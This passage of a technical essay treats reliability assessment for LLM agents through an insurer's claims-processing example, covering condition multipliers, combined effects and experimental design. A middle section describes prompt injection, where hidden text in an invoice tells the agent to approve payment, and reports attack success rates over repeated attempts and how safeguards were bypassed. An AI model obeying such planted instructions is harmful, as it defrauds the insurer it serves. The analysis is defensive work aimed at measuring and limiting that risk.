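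Suppose an analyst starts with α and β both equal to 0.5 and observes 2 failures in 1,000 cycles. Adding the failures to α and the successes to β gives α = 2.5 and β = 998.5, for a mean failure probability of 0.25%. The analyst can enter that figure in a fault tree without a nominal rate or a multiplier. Valiaveedu left the cells for these values blank, so the table is a template for future data. A claim letter has no single measurement like temperature, so an insurer would first have to define its own categories.

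*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* organises such categories into domains and subdomains. Coding might be a domain, with Python and C++ as subdomains. Results for Python also inform the estimate for C++, but results for law do not. The method then weights the estimates by how often each subdomain and domain occurs in the operational profile.

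It also calculates results from a range of starting assumptions instead of one. Suppose a model fails 3 of 10 tasks. An analyst who starts with α = 1 and β = 1 gets a mean failure probability of 33%, while one who starts with α = 1 and β = 9 gets 20%. After 300 failures in 1,000 tasks, the same analysts get 30.0% and 29.8%. Reporting both figures shows how much the estimate still depends on the starting assumptions.

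Sharing results between subdomains is most useful, but also riskiest, when the model has processed few examples of a new kind of input. OPT 30B failed on 14% of MNLI examples and 50% of PAWS examples, so either rate would have been a poor estimate of the other, even though both tasks involve comparing two sentences. An insurer could make a similar error if it used results from typed letters to estimate the failure rate on a few handwritten ones. It should send handwritten claims to human staff until it has enough labelled examples to estimate their failure rate separately.

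## Adversarial inputs and the limits of a multiplier

A claim can also differ from the insurer's test set because someone wrote it to make the model fail. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides an instruction in content that an agent will read during its task. A claimant might hide text in a repair invoice that tells the agent to approve the payment. The *Technical Blog* of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) explains that such attacks are possible because agents generally receive trusted instructions and outside data in a single input.

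A multiplier assumes that the frequency of a condition does not depend on the component's weaknesses. A control room doesn't get noisier because its operator copes badly with noise, and a flood doesn't produce more of certain forms because a model misreads them. An attacker, however, searches for the forms that the model misreads most, so "under attack" does not fit the model of one more condition with its own multiplier.

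### From the average input to the worst one

Suppose one in 100,000 of the letters policyholders might write would make the agent approve a payment it should refuse. Honest policyholders will then cause this failure about once in 100,000 claims. If the insurer improves the model until only one letter in a million has this effect, accidental failures become ten times rarer. But an attacker who finds one of the remaining letters can send it every time. The improvement protects against attack only by making such letters harder to find, and they may not become ten times harder to find.

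Zhao's formula sums O(x) × P(x) over all inputs, where O(x) is the chance of failure on an input and P(x) is how often that input occurs. Bad weather or a new form changes P(x) regardless of O(x), but an attacker picks an input for which O(x) is high. The analyst then needs the highest failure probability among the inputs the attacker can find, which depends on the attacker's skill as well as on the component.

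A measured attack success rate can therefore become outdated even if the model stays the same. In CAISI's tests of an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then used some of the tasks to develop new attacks for that model and tried them on others, where the best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, so they did not depend on details of the original one.

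### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Attackers can often try more than once. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With a 1% chance per attempt, an attacker succeeds 10% of the time within 10 attempts, 63% within 100 and 99% within 500.

Attempts are not independent if an attack always works on some inputs and never on others. Suppose an attack always works on one of 100 kinds of claim and never on the others. Its average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who picks one kind at random and tries it 100 times still has only a 1% chance of succeeding. An attacker who tries each kind once is certain to succeed.

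Learning from failed attempts raises the attacker's chances. If the chance of success starts at 1% and each failure raises it by a twentieth of its current value, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 88%, compared with 39% without learning.

Published success rates usually rise more slowly over repeated attempts than the formula predicts. The table compares CAISI's results with three sets of results for Anthropic's models, from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a VentureBeat article on Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. The last column is calculated from the success rate on one attempt.

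| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five malicious tasks | 57% | 25 | 80% | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Over 99.9% |
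| Claude Fable 5, fixed set of attacks | 0.6% | 15 | 6.5% | 8.6% |

If attempts against Opus 4.6 were independent, they would have reached the measured 78.6% after only eight tries. The likely explanation is that attempts succeed quickly in some scenarios and hardly ever in others. The type of task also matters a great deal, since Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment.

Extrapolating from a short test requires knowing how quickly an attacker's chance of failing every time shrinks as the number of attempts, n, grows. If every attempt has the same chance of success, p, the chance of failing every time is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks exponentially. If p instead varies evenly between 0 and 1 across scenarios, that chance averages 1/(n + 1), which shrinks much more slowly. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) found a similar contrast in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language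 Models*. Success grew polynomially with the number of sampled answers without an injected prompt, but could grow exponentially with one. An analyst who fitted the slower curve to weak attacks could badly underestimate a strong one.

### What a stronger attacker changes

Anthropic's results for two versions of one automated attacker show why "under attack" has no single multiplier. The security firm Gray Swan trained the first version on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets, and trained the second for longer and on more varied attacks. Each version then made 200 attempts per scenario against newer models with reasoning turned on. The ratios are calculated from the published rates.

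| Model | Success of first attacker | Success of stronger attacker | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 65 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 34 | 364 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 9.0 | 62 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 6.1 | 13 |

The stronger attacker also changed the ranking. Opus 5 resisted the first attacker better than Fable 5.1 did, but resisted the stronger one worse.

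Fable 5.1's figures partly reflect a safeguard that passes some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. All of the stronger attacker's successes came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Among requests that Opus 4.8 handled, the success rate rose from about 10% in the first test to almost 90% in the second. The overall rate rose less because Opus 4.8's share of requests fell from about 95% to 64%.

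The effect of reasoning depended on the attacker too. Turning reasoning on lowered the first attacker's success rate against Opus 5 from 3.61% to 2.68%, but raised the stronger attacker's from 84.94% to 90.93%. Against Sonnet 5, it roughly halved the stronger attacker's success rate, from 40.30% to 19.47%. An engineer who measured the effect on Opus 5 with the first attacker would have wrongly expected reasoning to lower the stronger attacker's success rate as well.

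Even a safeguard that greatly reduces success per attempt may do little against a persistent attacker. Anthropic also tested software that inspects the results of an agent's tools for hidden instructions. This lowered the stronger attacker's success rate per attempt against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%, a factor of 4.4. But the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the software.

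Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real conditions, because attackers rarely know the exact target and repeated attempts make detection more likely. On a fixed set of attacks from public competitions, Fable 5.1 failed only 1.0% of the time within 15 attempts. But CAISI's new attacks worked on tasks that their designers had not used to develop them, and attackers can practise elsewhere. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes more than 250,000 attempts against 13 models, all of which failed at least once. Attacks developed against robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way around. An insurer that blocks a customer after three suspicious claims may therefore see only the last few of an attacker's many attempts.

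The same problem limits what a test without failures can show. If 6,000 randomly chosen ordinary claims produced no failures, the insurer could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 0.05%. Willison (2026), commenting on a test in which 6,000 attacks had failed, wrote that this was no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach. The 0.05% bound doesn't cover a new attacker, because it applies only to future inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs.

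Buyers often can't compare how models withstand repeated attacks. In spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published attack success rates by number of attempts, OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks, and Google published no prompt injection results. The route of an attack also matters. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI's later tests showed that attacks typed directly into a chat rarely worked, while those that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often.

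### A separate event, or a measure of effort

A fault tree can include attacks as a separate branch. In *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection*, McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007) assess the likelihood of a threat separately from a site's vulnerability to it. An insurer could likewise enter "a claim contains a hidden instruction" as an initiating event and "the agent follows it" as a second event that must also occur. If one claim in 5,000 contains such an instruction and the agent follows 30% of them, attacks succeed on 0.006% of claims. Accidental failures stay in another branch, with their own base rate and multipliers.

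The 30% still assumes a particular kind of attacker, so an analyst could add the attacker's effort to the tree as an explicit condition, with one probability for someone who spends an hour and another for someone who spends a month. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures safeguards this way, by how long experts take to find a jailbreak, a technique that overrides them. Finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as long for one model as for another released within six months of it. Even so, every system UK AISI tested had jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of harmful request.

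The effort needed to find an attack is a better scale than a multiplier for "attack present", but it describes only the first discovery. An attack that takes an expert a month to find may take someone else a minute to copy. The insurer would have to estimate how quickly working attacks spread and revise its figures whenever someone publishes one.

### When the threat depends on the weakness

Both approaches need an estimate of how often attacks occur, but attackers may choose when and where to attack based on the defences. Counterterrorism analysts had the same problem when they calculated risk with a formula that multiplies the probability of an attack (threat), the probability that it succeeds (vulnerability) and the resulting loss (consequence). Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that such methods can misdirect spending on defence,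 partly because the formula omits correlations between its terms, which can reverse the ranking of risks.

Suppose an insurer has two agents, and a successful attack on either would cost the same. Software updates leave the first agent vulnerable in 10% of weeks, and attackers target it in 10% of weeks, so the formula gives a 1% chance of a successful attack per week. The second agent is vulnerable in 20% of weeks and is attacked just as often, which gives 2%. But if attackers can test the first agent with harmless claims and strike only when it is vulnerable, they succeed in 10% of weeks. The first agent is then the riskier one, with five times the second agent's rate of successful attacks. These attackers deliberately create the correlation between attacks and vulnerability, whereas the flood in the alarm-filter example degraded the filter and the operator together without anyone intending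 it.

Defences can also move the threat elsewhere. Suppose the insurer has enough staff to review all claims sent by email, or half of the claims sent by email and half of those sent through its website. Review lowers an attack's chance of success to 2% on either route. Last year, 80% of attacks came by email. Each success costs $10,000, and all figures are invented:

| Human review | Attack success by email | Attack success by website | Expected loss per attack, last year's mix | Expected loss per attack, attackers choose the weaker route |
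|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 20% | $2,800 | $3,000 |
| Email only | 2% | 20% | $560 | $2,000 |
| Both, half each | 16% | 11% | $1,500 | $1,600 |

Last year's mix favours reviewing only email, but attackers who notice the review will switch to the website, so splitting the staff is better against them. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes Cox's recommendation to model the defender as predicting the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then choosing a defence accordingly.

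Adversarial risk analysis also treats the attacker's goals, knowledge and resources as uncertain. The analyst assigns probabilities to them, works out what each kind of attacker would do, and averages the results. In the example, if some attackers would find the weaker route and the rest follow last year's mix, splitting the staff is better when the first group is more than about 70% of attackers, so the insurer can decide without knowing the exact share.

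The method is less reliable for estimating a failure probability for a safety claim, which requires more precision. Analysts have little data on attackers' goals, and attackers who learn of the insurer's analysis can change their plans. The result may still help in choosing between defences, much as rough rankings of human error help designers.

### Where multipliers still apply

Multipliers remain usable for accidental failures. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) stresses that agents can cause security problems without an attacker, for example by approving a refund on some identical requests and refusing it on others. Suppose a company uses a model to index its own old records, which outsiders can't alter. It could apply a measured multiplier for poor scans if that multiplier had proved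 stable for similar tasks and models.

An insurer that accepts files from the public can use the same multiplier only for honest claims. If poor scans triple the model's failure rate, a dishonest claimant has a reason to send one, and may also choose the kind of blur that hides a particular number. Poor scans would then become both more common and more harmful. To estimate losses from dishonest claims, the insurer needs tests in which attackers adapt to its system, and new tests after each change to the model or its safeguards.

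The insurer can also limit the damage from attacks that no test has found. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) warns that training models to resist attacks is not enough, because attackers always find workarounds. Willison advises against using agents where a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage. If separate software requires a person to approve every payment above $500, and the agent can't change that rule, a hidden instruction can't release a larger payment by itself. The insurer would also need a limit on total payments, since an attacker could otherwise send many claims for $499.

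## Do condition effects multiply, add or overlap?

Conditions often occur together. An insurer's agent may have to read a poor scan in a long file on a day when nobody is free to check its work. Even with a reliable multiplier for each condition, an analyst has to settle three questions before combining them:

1. On what scale do the effects combine? They might add, or they might multiply the probability or the odds of failure.
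2. Do the conditions interact, so that the effect of one depends on the level of another?
3. Do two factors describe the same cause of failure? If so, using both is double counting.

### One base rate and several answers

Suppose the agent fails on 2% of claims, and each of two conditions alone raises that to 10%. The failure rate when both conditions are present depends on how the failures arise.

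If the two conditions are "poor scan" and "low resolution", they may describe the same problem, in which case the rate stays at 10%. If each condition causes its own failures, each adds about 8 percentage points, and the rate rises to about 18%.

The effects multiply when each condition weakens a different safeguard. Suppose the model misreads 10% of claims and a human reviewer overlooks 20% of the misreadings, which gives the base rate of 2%. Poor scans raise misreadings to 50%, so 10% of claims fail. With good scans but no reviewer, every misreading gets through, so 10% also fail. With poor scans and no reviewer, 50% fail.

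The odds scale gives a result between adding and multiplying probabilities. Each condition multiplies the odds of failure by 5.44, so both together give a failure rate of 38%. The table repeats the calculation for other base rates, with each condition alone still multiplying the failure rate by five:

| Neither condition | Either one alone | Both, adding the increases | Both, multiplying odds | Both, multiplying probabilities |
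|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1% | 1.8% | 4.8% | 5% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 38% | 50% |
| 10% | 50% | 90% | 90% | 250% |

When failures are rare, multiplying odds and multiplying probabilities give nearly the same answer, but adding gives less than half as much. So even for a very reliable component, an analyst must choose between adding and multiplying. The differences between the methods grow with each new condition. At a base rate of 2%, a third condition of the same strength gives 26% by adding, 77% by multiplying odds and an impossible 250% by multiplying probabilities.

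Whether two conditions interact can also depend on the scale. If both together produced a failure rate of 38%, there would be no interaction on the odds scale, but the rate would be higher than predicted by adding and lower than predicted by multiplying probabilities. A claim that two conditions interact is incomplete without the scale.

### Why the human methods multiply

Most developers of human reliability methods chose multiplication for reasons other than evidence. Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023) interviewed eight developers and researchers for *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The interviewees generally described multiplication as a convention, which the review traces to THERP. Some also liked that it gives higher, more cautious estimates.

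One developer who worked on NARA recalled data in which several factors together did more harm than the sum of their separate effects, but the developer interviewed about HEART knew of no consistent evidence for this. The HEART developer also mentioned that noise offsets some of the effect of lost sleep.

Baweja and colleagues also reviewed experiments on combined conditions, such as heat with noise. The results were mixed but mostly suggested that the effects add, and combinations rarely did more harm than the sum of their separate effects. But many of the studies covered only one or two factors, and some measured general performance instead of errors. One examined how ability and conscientiousness relate to job performance.

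Effects that add on a performance score don't necessarily add on a failure rate. Suppose people's scores follow a bell curve, and a person fails when their score falls below a threshold, which happens 2% of the time. Heat alone and noise alone each lower the average score enough to raise the failure rate to 10%. If the two drops in score add, the failure rate with both heat and noise is 31%. Adding the two increases in failure rate instead would give 18%.

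The word "additive" can mislead in another way. SLIM (Success Likelihood Index Methodology) adds up experts' weighted ratings of the factors, so Baweja and colleagues classify it as additive. But the sum determines the logarithm of the human error probability (HEP), so a given change in one rating multiplies the HEP by a fixed amount.

The NRC's current tool, IDHEAS-ECA, does add multipliers. The analyst first gets a base HEP from three factors: the available information, the complexity of the task and the familiarity of the scenario. Up to 17 other factors then have weights, which work like multipliers but combine differently:

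HEP = base HEP × (1 + sum of (weight − 1)) / recovery factor

The recovery factor reflects the chance of correcting the error. Two weights of 5 give 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, whereas multiplying them would give 25. With a base HEP of 2% and a recovery factor of 1, the result is 18%, which matches the table above.

Adding the weights does not keep the HEP below 1. Baweja and colleagues took the three heaviest weights for each of five kinds of failure and varied the base HEP, which gave 3,671 scenarios per kind:

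| Kind of failure | Share of HEPs above 1 | Highest HEP |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 86% | 48.0 |
| Decision making | 80% | 26.1 |
| Execution | 28% | 19.9 |
| Detection | 20% | 18.7 |
| Team coordination | 2% | 1.8 |

The review's main text puts these shares at about 1% to nearly 50%. Those figures conflict with its detailed results and look like a mix-up with the highest HEPs. The scenarios were deliberately severe, so the shares don't show how often an ordinary analysis would produce an HEP above 1. Baweja and colleagues recommend an S-shaped transformation that keeps the HEPs in order and below 1. SPAR-H's odds formula does the same if an analyst uses it throughout.

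### Conditions that occur together

All but one of the interviewed developers believed the factors depend on one another, although most methods treat them as independent. Dependence can mean that factors tend to occur together, or that one changes the effect of another. For example, hot days and crowded beaches tend to occur together, but it doesn't follow that a crowd makes heat more dangerous.

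Takao and colleagues studied how such correlations could affect SPAR-H's multipliers, using values that other researchers had calculated from incident reports at Korean nuclear plants. Available time and stress had a correlation of 0.651, experience and procedures 0.646, and stress and complexity 0.588. Displays and fitness for duty were almost uncorrelated, at −0.046.

Takao and colleagues assumed that SPAR-H's multiplier of 5 for high complexity already includes the stress that usually comes with it. If x is the multiplier for complexity alone and ρ is the correlation, the expected multiplier for the accompanying stress is 1 + ρ(x − 1), and the two must multiply to 5:

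x × (1 + ρ(x − 1)) = 5

With ρ = 0.588, x is 2.59. By the same reasoning, the multiplier for extreme stress drops from 5 to 2.59. An analyst who rates both factors at their worst would multiply the base rate by 6.7 instead of 25, which lowers the HEP for a diagnosis from 0.25 to 0.067.

This correction is right only if the original multiplier came from situations in which stress and complexity rose together. If researchers had raised complexity while holding stress constant, the multiplier of 5 would describe complexity alone and need no correction, even if the two often occur together in plants. It is unclear how much the THERP estimates behind SPAR-H's complexity multiplier reflect stress. The calculation shows how large the double counting could be, but it doesn't provide better multipliers.

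Factors can also correlate because their definitions overlap. Laumann and Rasmussen criticised SPAR-H, for example, for treating time pressure as stress. In *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors*, Groth (2009) rewrote the list of factors to remove such overlaps before looking for real connections among them.

Groth analysed 158 human failures at nuclear plants, with the factors merged into nine groups. Heavy workload or stress often appeared with poor training (a correlation of 0.514) and with complexity (0.463). Groth used factor analysis, which groups variables that vary together, to identify four "error contexts". The most important combined problems with training, teamwork, workload and complexity. Another combined a poor attitude and a poor organisational culture with adequate knowledge, for example when an experienced supervisor relied on memory instead of checking a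 procedure.

Groth defines an error context as a combination of factors that makes error more likely than the factors would separately. Records of failures alone can't show that a combination has this effect, because it might be just as common when people succeed. Groth gives a formula based on Bayes' theorem that would account for this, but it requires data on successes, and the available reports contained too little detail about them.

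Looking only at failures can also distort correlations between conditions. Suppose each of two conditions is present on half of all shifts, independently of the other. If their effects add as in the earlier example, the failure rates are 2% with neither, 10% with either alone and 18% with both. The first condition is then present in 64% of failures that occur with the second and 83% of failures that occur without it. The conditions look negatively correlated even though they occur independently. If their effects multiplied instead, the failure rate with both would be 50%. The first condition would then be present in 83% of failures with or without the second, and there would be no correlation.

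A positive correlation among failures can mean that conditions occur together, that their combined effect is greater than the product of their separate effects, or that investigators tend to report them together. Groth suspects that reporting explains one odd result, in which good organisational culture was associated with more machinery problems. Plants with a good culture may be more willing to report such problems.

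One condition can also act through another, which statisticians call mediation. *Performance shaping factor dependency assessment*, a study of aviation accident reports, found significant mediation in 16 combinations of factors. In eight of them, the indirect effect exceeded 20%, which was large enough by the study's criterion to include in an analysis.

Mediation occurs in language models too. Rodionov and colleagues found that even a few hundred tokens of irrelevant text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18% on average, and that longer prompts shortened it by 50%. If an insurer measures the effect of long prompts without fixing how long the model reasons, the result already includes any harm from shorter reasoning. A separate multiplier for short reasoning would count that harm again.

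### Three multipliers for one long task

Longer tasks usually involve more steps, more tool output and a longer context. In a made-up example, an insurer's agent fails on 20 of 1,000 short claims and 80 of 1,000 long ones. Every long claim requires more steps, and the tools return more text, which lengthens the context.

The agent fails on 2% of short claims and 8% of long ones, a ratio of 4. Comparing claims by number of steps, context length or amount of tool output gives the same ratio each time, because each comparison puts the same claims in the same two groups. Multiplying the 2% baseline by all three ratios gives 2% × 4 × 4 × 4 = 128% for long claims. Adding the three increases of 6 percentage points to the baseline gives 20%, which is still far above the actual 8%, so adding instead of multiplying doesn't fix the double counting.

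To separate the causes, engineers could rerun the long claims with software that trims the tool output and keeps the context short. If 50 of the 1,000 claims then fail, the extra steps raise the failure rate from 2% to 5%, a factor of 2.5, and the extra text raises it from 5% to 8%, a factor of 1.6. The two factors multiply to 4, which matches the overall rise from 2% to 8%. This test can't separate the effect of context length from that of tool output, because the engineers would change both together.

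In the proof experiment in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, proof depth and context length had a correlation of 0.97 because each text contained only what its proof needed. The regression therefore could not reliably separate their effects. Using the same text for proofs of different depths reduced the correlation to 0.0003.

For coding agents, the number of steps or the difficulty of the task may matter more than context length. *ProgramDistill* (2026) tested nine models on tasks built from web applications at eight levels of depth. Most of the growth in context length occurred by level 4, but scores kept falling after that. Scores also fell with depth among runs with similar context lengths. At any one depth, the correlation between prompt size and score was only −0.20 to −0.05.

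Those correlations don't prove that length is harmless, because an agent's own choices affect how long its context becomes. An agent may read more files because it is lost or because it is thorough. After the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks, longer prompts were associated with slightly higher scores (a correlation of 0.11).

*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) varied the amount of text directly, using prompts that required models to process many items. Padding each item from about 136 to 326 tokens hardly changed the success rate when the number of items stayed the same. An insurer that sends claims in batches should therefore check that length does separate harm before adding a length penalty to a measured penalty for batch size.

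*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) compared the effects of adding answer options and adding irrelevant text. Up to 7,520 extra tokens of text did not reproduce the losses caused by more options. The text still affected accuracy in some cases, raising Phi-4-mini's on HotpotQA by an average of 6.4 percentage points and lowering Llama-3.1-8B's on a task called MIMIC by 6.5 points.

Even when a single condition is repeated, its effects can overlap. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) hid a sentence containing a number among 50 distracting sentences, some of which were decoys identical to the right one except for the number. One decoy lowered accuracy by about a third and two by about two thirds, but after the first few, further decoys made little difference. Applying a multiplier for each decoy would keep raising the estimated failure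 rate after the real effect had levelled off.

These results don't justify ignoring context length. Du and colleagues found that longer contexts hurt performance even when they put the needed facts at the beginning and end of the text, where models usually find them most easily. But the effect varied, and Gemini 2.0's score on school maths problems rose by 8.6% when they added 30,000 blank spaces. An analyst needs evidence that length harms performance on the task at hand, beyond the harm other factors already cover.

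### Experiments that cross two conditions

Testing two conditions separately and together shows how their effects combine. In published experiments, some joint effects are smaller than the product of the separate effects, and others are larger.

*Instruction Capacity* (2026) varied the length of a word list and measured how well models handled words at different positions in the answer. The joint effect of length and position was smaller than multiplying their separate effects would predict. The paper first fitted a statistical model in which each shifted the log-odds of success by a fixed amount, which is the same as multiplying the odds by a fixed factor. But the effect of length depended on position. Doubling the list's length lowered the log-odds of success by 1.4 to 1.8 at the start of the answer, which multiplies the odds of failure by about 4 to 6, but had almost no effect deep in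 the answer.

The researchers replaced the two separate effects with a grid with a separate value for each combination of length and position. An engineer could do the same for any pair of conditions that interact strongly, but would have to measure every cell.

*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) reports an interaction in the other direction. Telling models to reason for longer lowered their accuracy by an estimated 17.3 percentage points on questions with uncertain answers, but did no harm on matched questions with definite answers. An analyst who measured the instruction's effect only on the definite questions would get a multiplier of 1 and miss the loss on the uncertain ones. Changing the scale can't remove this interaction, because an instruction that doesn't change a failure rate doesn't change the odds either.

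The interaction depends on the model. The evidence was decisive for three Qwen models and weaker for two frontier models, while phi3.5 showed the opposite effect, so an engineer can't assume that a grid measured on one model applies to another.

Task difficulty can also change the size of a condition's effect. Rodionov and colleagues ran 30 olympiad maths problems 50 times each, with and without a long irrelevant text. Most of the drop in accuracy came from problems of medium or high difficulty. If a multiplier for irrelevant text were measured on easy problems, it would be too low for hard ones.

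The largest combined effects come from tests on robots. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested robot-control models under one, two or three disturbances at once. Three of the combinations cut the success rate to between 9.2% and 12.9%, although the robots succeeded 69.6% to 99.2% of the time under each disturbance alone.

The researchers caution that a low joint success rate alone doesn't prove an interaction, since separate failures also accumulate. By a rough calculation from their figures, the robots would still succeed at least 48% of the time under two disturbances and 34% under three if every disturbance were as harmful as the worst one and caused failures independently. The measured rates are far lower, so independent failures alone can't explain them.

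Multiplying odds might explain some of the drop. If the robots failed 2% of the time without any disturbance, and two disturbances each raised that rate to 30.4% on their own, multiplying the odds would predict a 90% failure rate when both were present. That is close to the measured 87% to 91%, but milder disturbances would give a lower figure. The results can therefore look like a sudden collapse on the probability scale even if the effects simply multiply on the odds scale.

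Average success rates can also hide changes in opposite directions. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) compared robot task outcomes under each of six disturbances alone with outcomes under all six at once. Some combinations cause "emergent failures", in which the robot succeeds under each disturbance alone but fails under all of them together. There can also be "compensated successes", in which it fails under at least one disturbance alone but succeeds under all of them together.

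Suppose a robot passes all six separate tests on 60 of 100 tasks and passes the combined test on 50. The difference of ten could come from 10 emergent failures, or from 30 emergent failures and 20 compensated successes. The second case would worry a safety engineer more, because 30 tasks that looked safe in the separate tests failed in the combined one. The study warns that these counts are not very informative when success rates are close to zero, because few further failures are possible.

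Pairing outcomes by task can also reveal overlap. If poor scans and long files each cause failures on 20 of 100 claims, an insurer can check whether the same 20 claims fail in each case. If so, combining the two conditions may cause few additional failures. If the two sets share no claims, at least 40 could fail when both conditions are present.

The effects of unfamiliar inputs also vary in how they combine with other conditions. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) says that earlier studies mostly tested one shift at a time. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with real shifts, was an early exception. On two of its datasets, PovertyMap and FMoW, moving to unfamiliar domains widened the performance gap between groups. On its Amazon reviews dataset, performance on the groups was similar whether or not the users were new.

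### Combining effects before the joint rate is known

An analyst often has to estimate a joint failure rate before anyone has measured it. Road-safety engineers have the same problem when they combine several road improvements. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Multiplicative Method* tells them to multiply the effects only when they can presume that the improvements are independent and do not overlap. Otherwise the product may be too high or too low.

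An insurer could start by listing how each condition causes failures and keeping one factor for each cause. For long claims, that might be a single factor for task length, measured so that it includes the effects of the usual growth in context and tool output. The insurer would need to remeasure this factor if it changed how the scaffold trims its memory, because long tasks would then leave a different amount of text in the context.

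For the remaining conditions, the insurer could calculate the joint rate in several ways and check whether its decision changes. In the example with a base rate of 2%, adding gives 18%, multiplying odds gives 38% and multiplying probabilities gives 50%. If the insurer sends claims to a person whenever the estimated failure rate exceeds 15%, all three results send the claim to a person. If the limit is 30%, only the last two do, and the insurer should test the agent with both conditions present. The true rate could also fall outside the range of these results, since some of the robots' failures went well beyond what was expected from their separate tests.

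## Experiments that measure condition effects

One experiment can measure several condition effects and show which of them interact. Suppose an insurer's agent reads a claim file and decides how much to pay. The engineers choose seven conditions and define two levels of each:

| Label | Condition | Reference level | Adverse level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Context length | Claim file only | 30,000 tokens of unrelated letters added |
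| B | Scan quality | Clear | Blurred |
| C | Instructions | In one message | Spread over three messages |
| D | Reasoning budget | 32,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
| E | Deadline note | None | Note that the claim is overdue |
| F | Policy search | Works normally | First call returns an error |
| G | Checking | Second model checks the answer | No check |

The seven reference levels together form the reference condition. The engineers can apply either level of each condition to the same claim. They can't vary task length this way, because a longer claim is a different claim, so they record each claim's length. They test attacks separately because attackers adapt. No wording of the prompt is clearly the adverse one, so they write five versions and use each equally often in every setup.

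### Sixteen setups or 64

A full factorial design tests all 2^7 = 128 combinations of seven two-level conditions. Changing one condition at a time takes only eight setups, but it estimates each effect less precisely for the same number of runs. With 16,000 runs in total, each setup would get 2,000, so each effect would come from comparing 2,000 runs with 2,000 others. If the setups instead change several conditions at once in a balanced way, each condition is at its adverse level in half of all runs, so each effect comes from comparing 8,000 runs with the other 8,000.

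A balanced design can use as few as 16 of the 128 setups. One has no adverse conditions and one has all seven. Seven have three adverse conditions each: ABD, ACF, AEG, BCG, BEF, CDE and DFG. Each of the other seven has the four conditions missing from one of these, so ABD is matched with CEFG. Scans are blurred in eight of the 16 setups, and each of the other six conditions is adverse in four of those eight. The engineers can therefore estimate the main effect of blur, its average effect across the setups, without mixing in the main effects of the other conditions.

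This fraction can't show which pairs of conditions interact. A and B have matching levels (both adverse or both reference) in the same eight setups as C and E, and as F and G. Extra harm from combining long files with blurred scans would therefore look the same in the results as extra harm from combining scattered instructions with a deadline note. The 21 possible pairs fall into seven such groups of three. To find out which pair in a group is responsible, the engineers could test the group's six conditions one at a time and each of its three pairs together, which takes nine more setups.

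Testing only the 64 setups with an even number of adverse conditions separates all 21 pairwise interactions. A well-chosen fraction of 32 setups leaves only six of them confused with one another. Small fractions also rely on larger interactions being negligible. In the 16-setup design, for example, a three-way interaction can look like a main effect. The robots that failed under three simultaneous disturbances are a reason to check that assumption.

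The engineers run the same 1,000 claims in every setup and start each run in a fresh session. They shuffle the order of the runs so that if the provider updates the model halfway through, the update affects all setups about equally. They also keep the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, at the level they will use in service. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide from Anthropic, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. Lowering it changes the model's behaviour and can turn variation between runs into variation between questions, which repeating the runs doesn't average out.

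### How many runs

For independent runs, this formula gives the number needed at each level to tell two failure rates apart:

runs per level = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

| Failure rates to tell apart | Independent runs per level |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
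| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% and 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |

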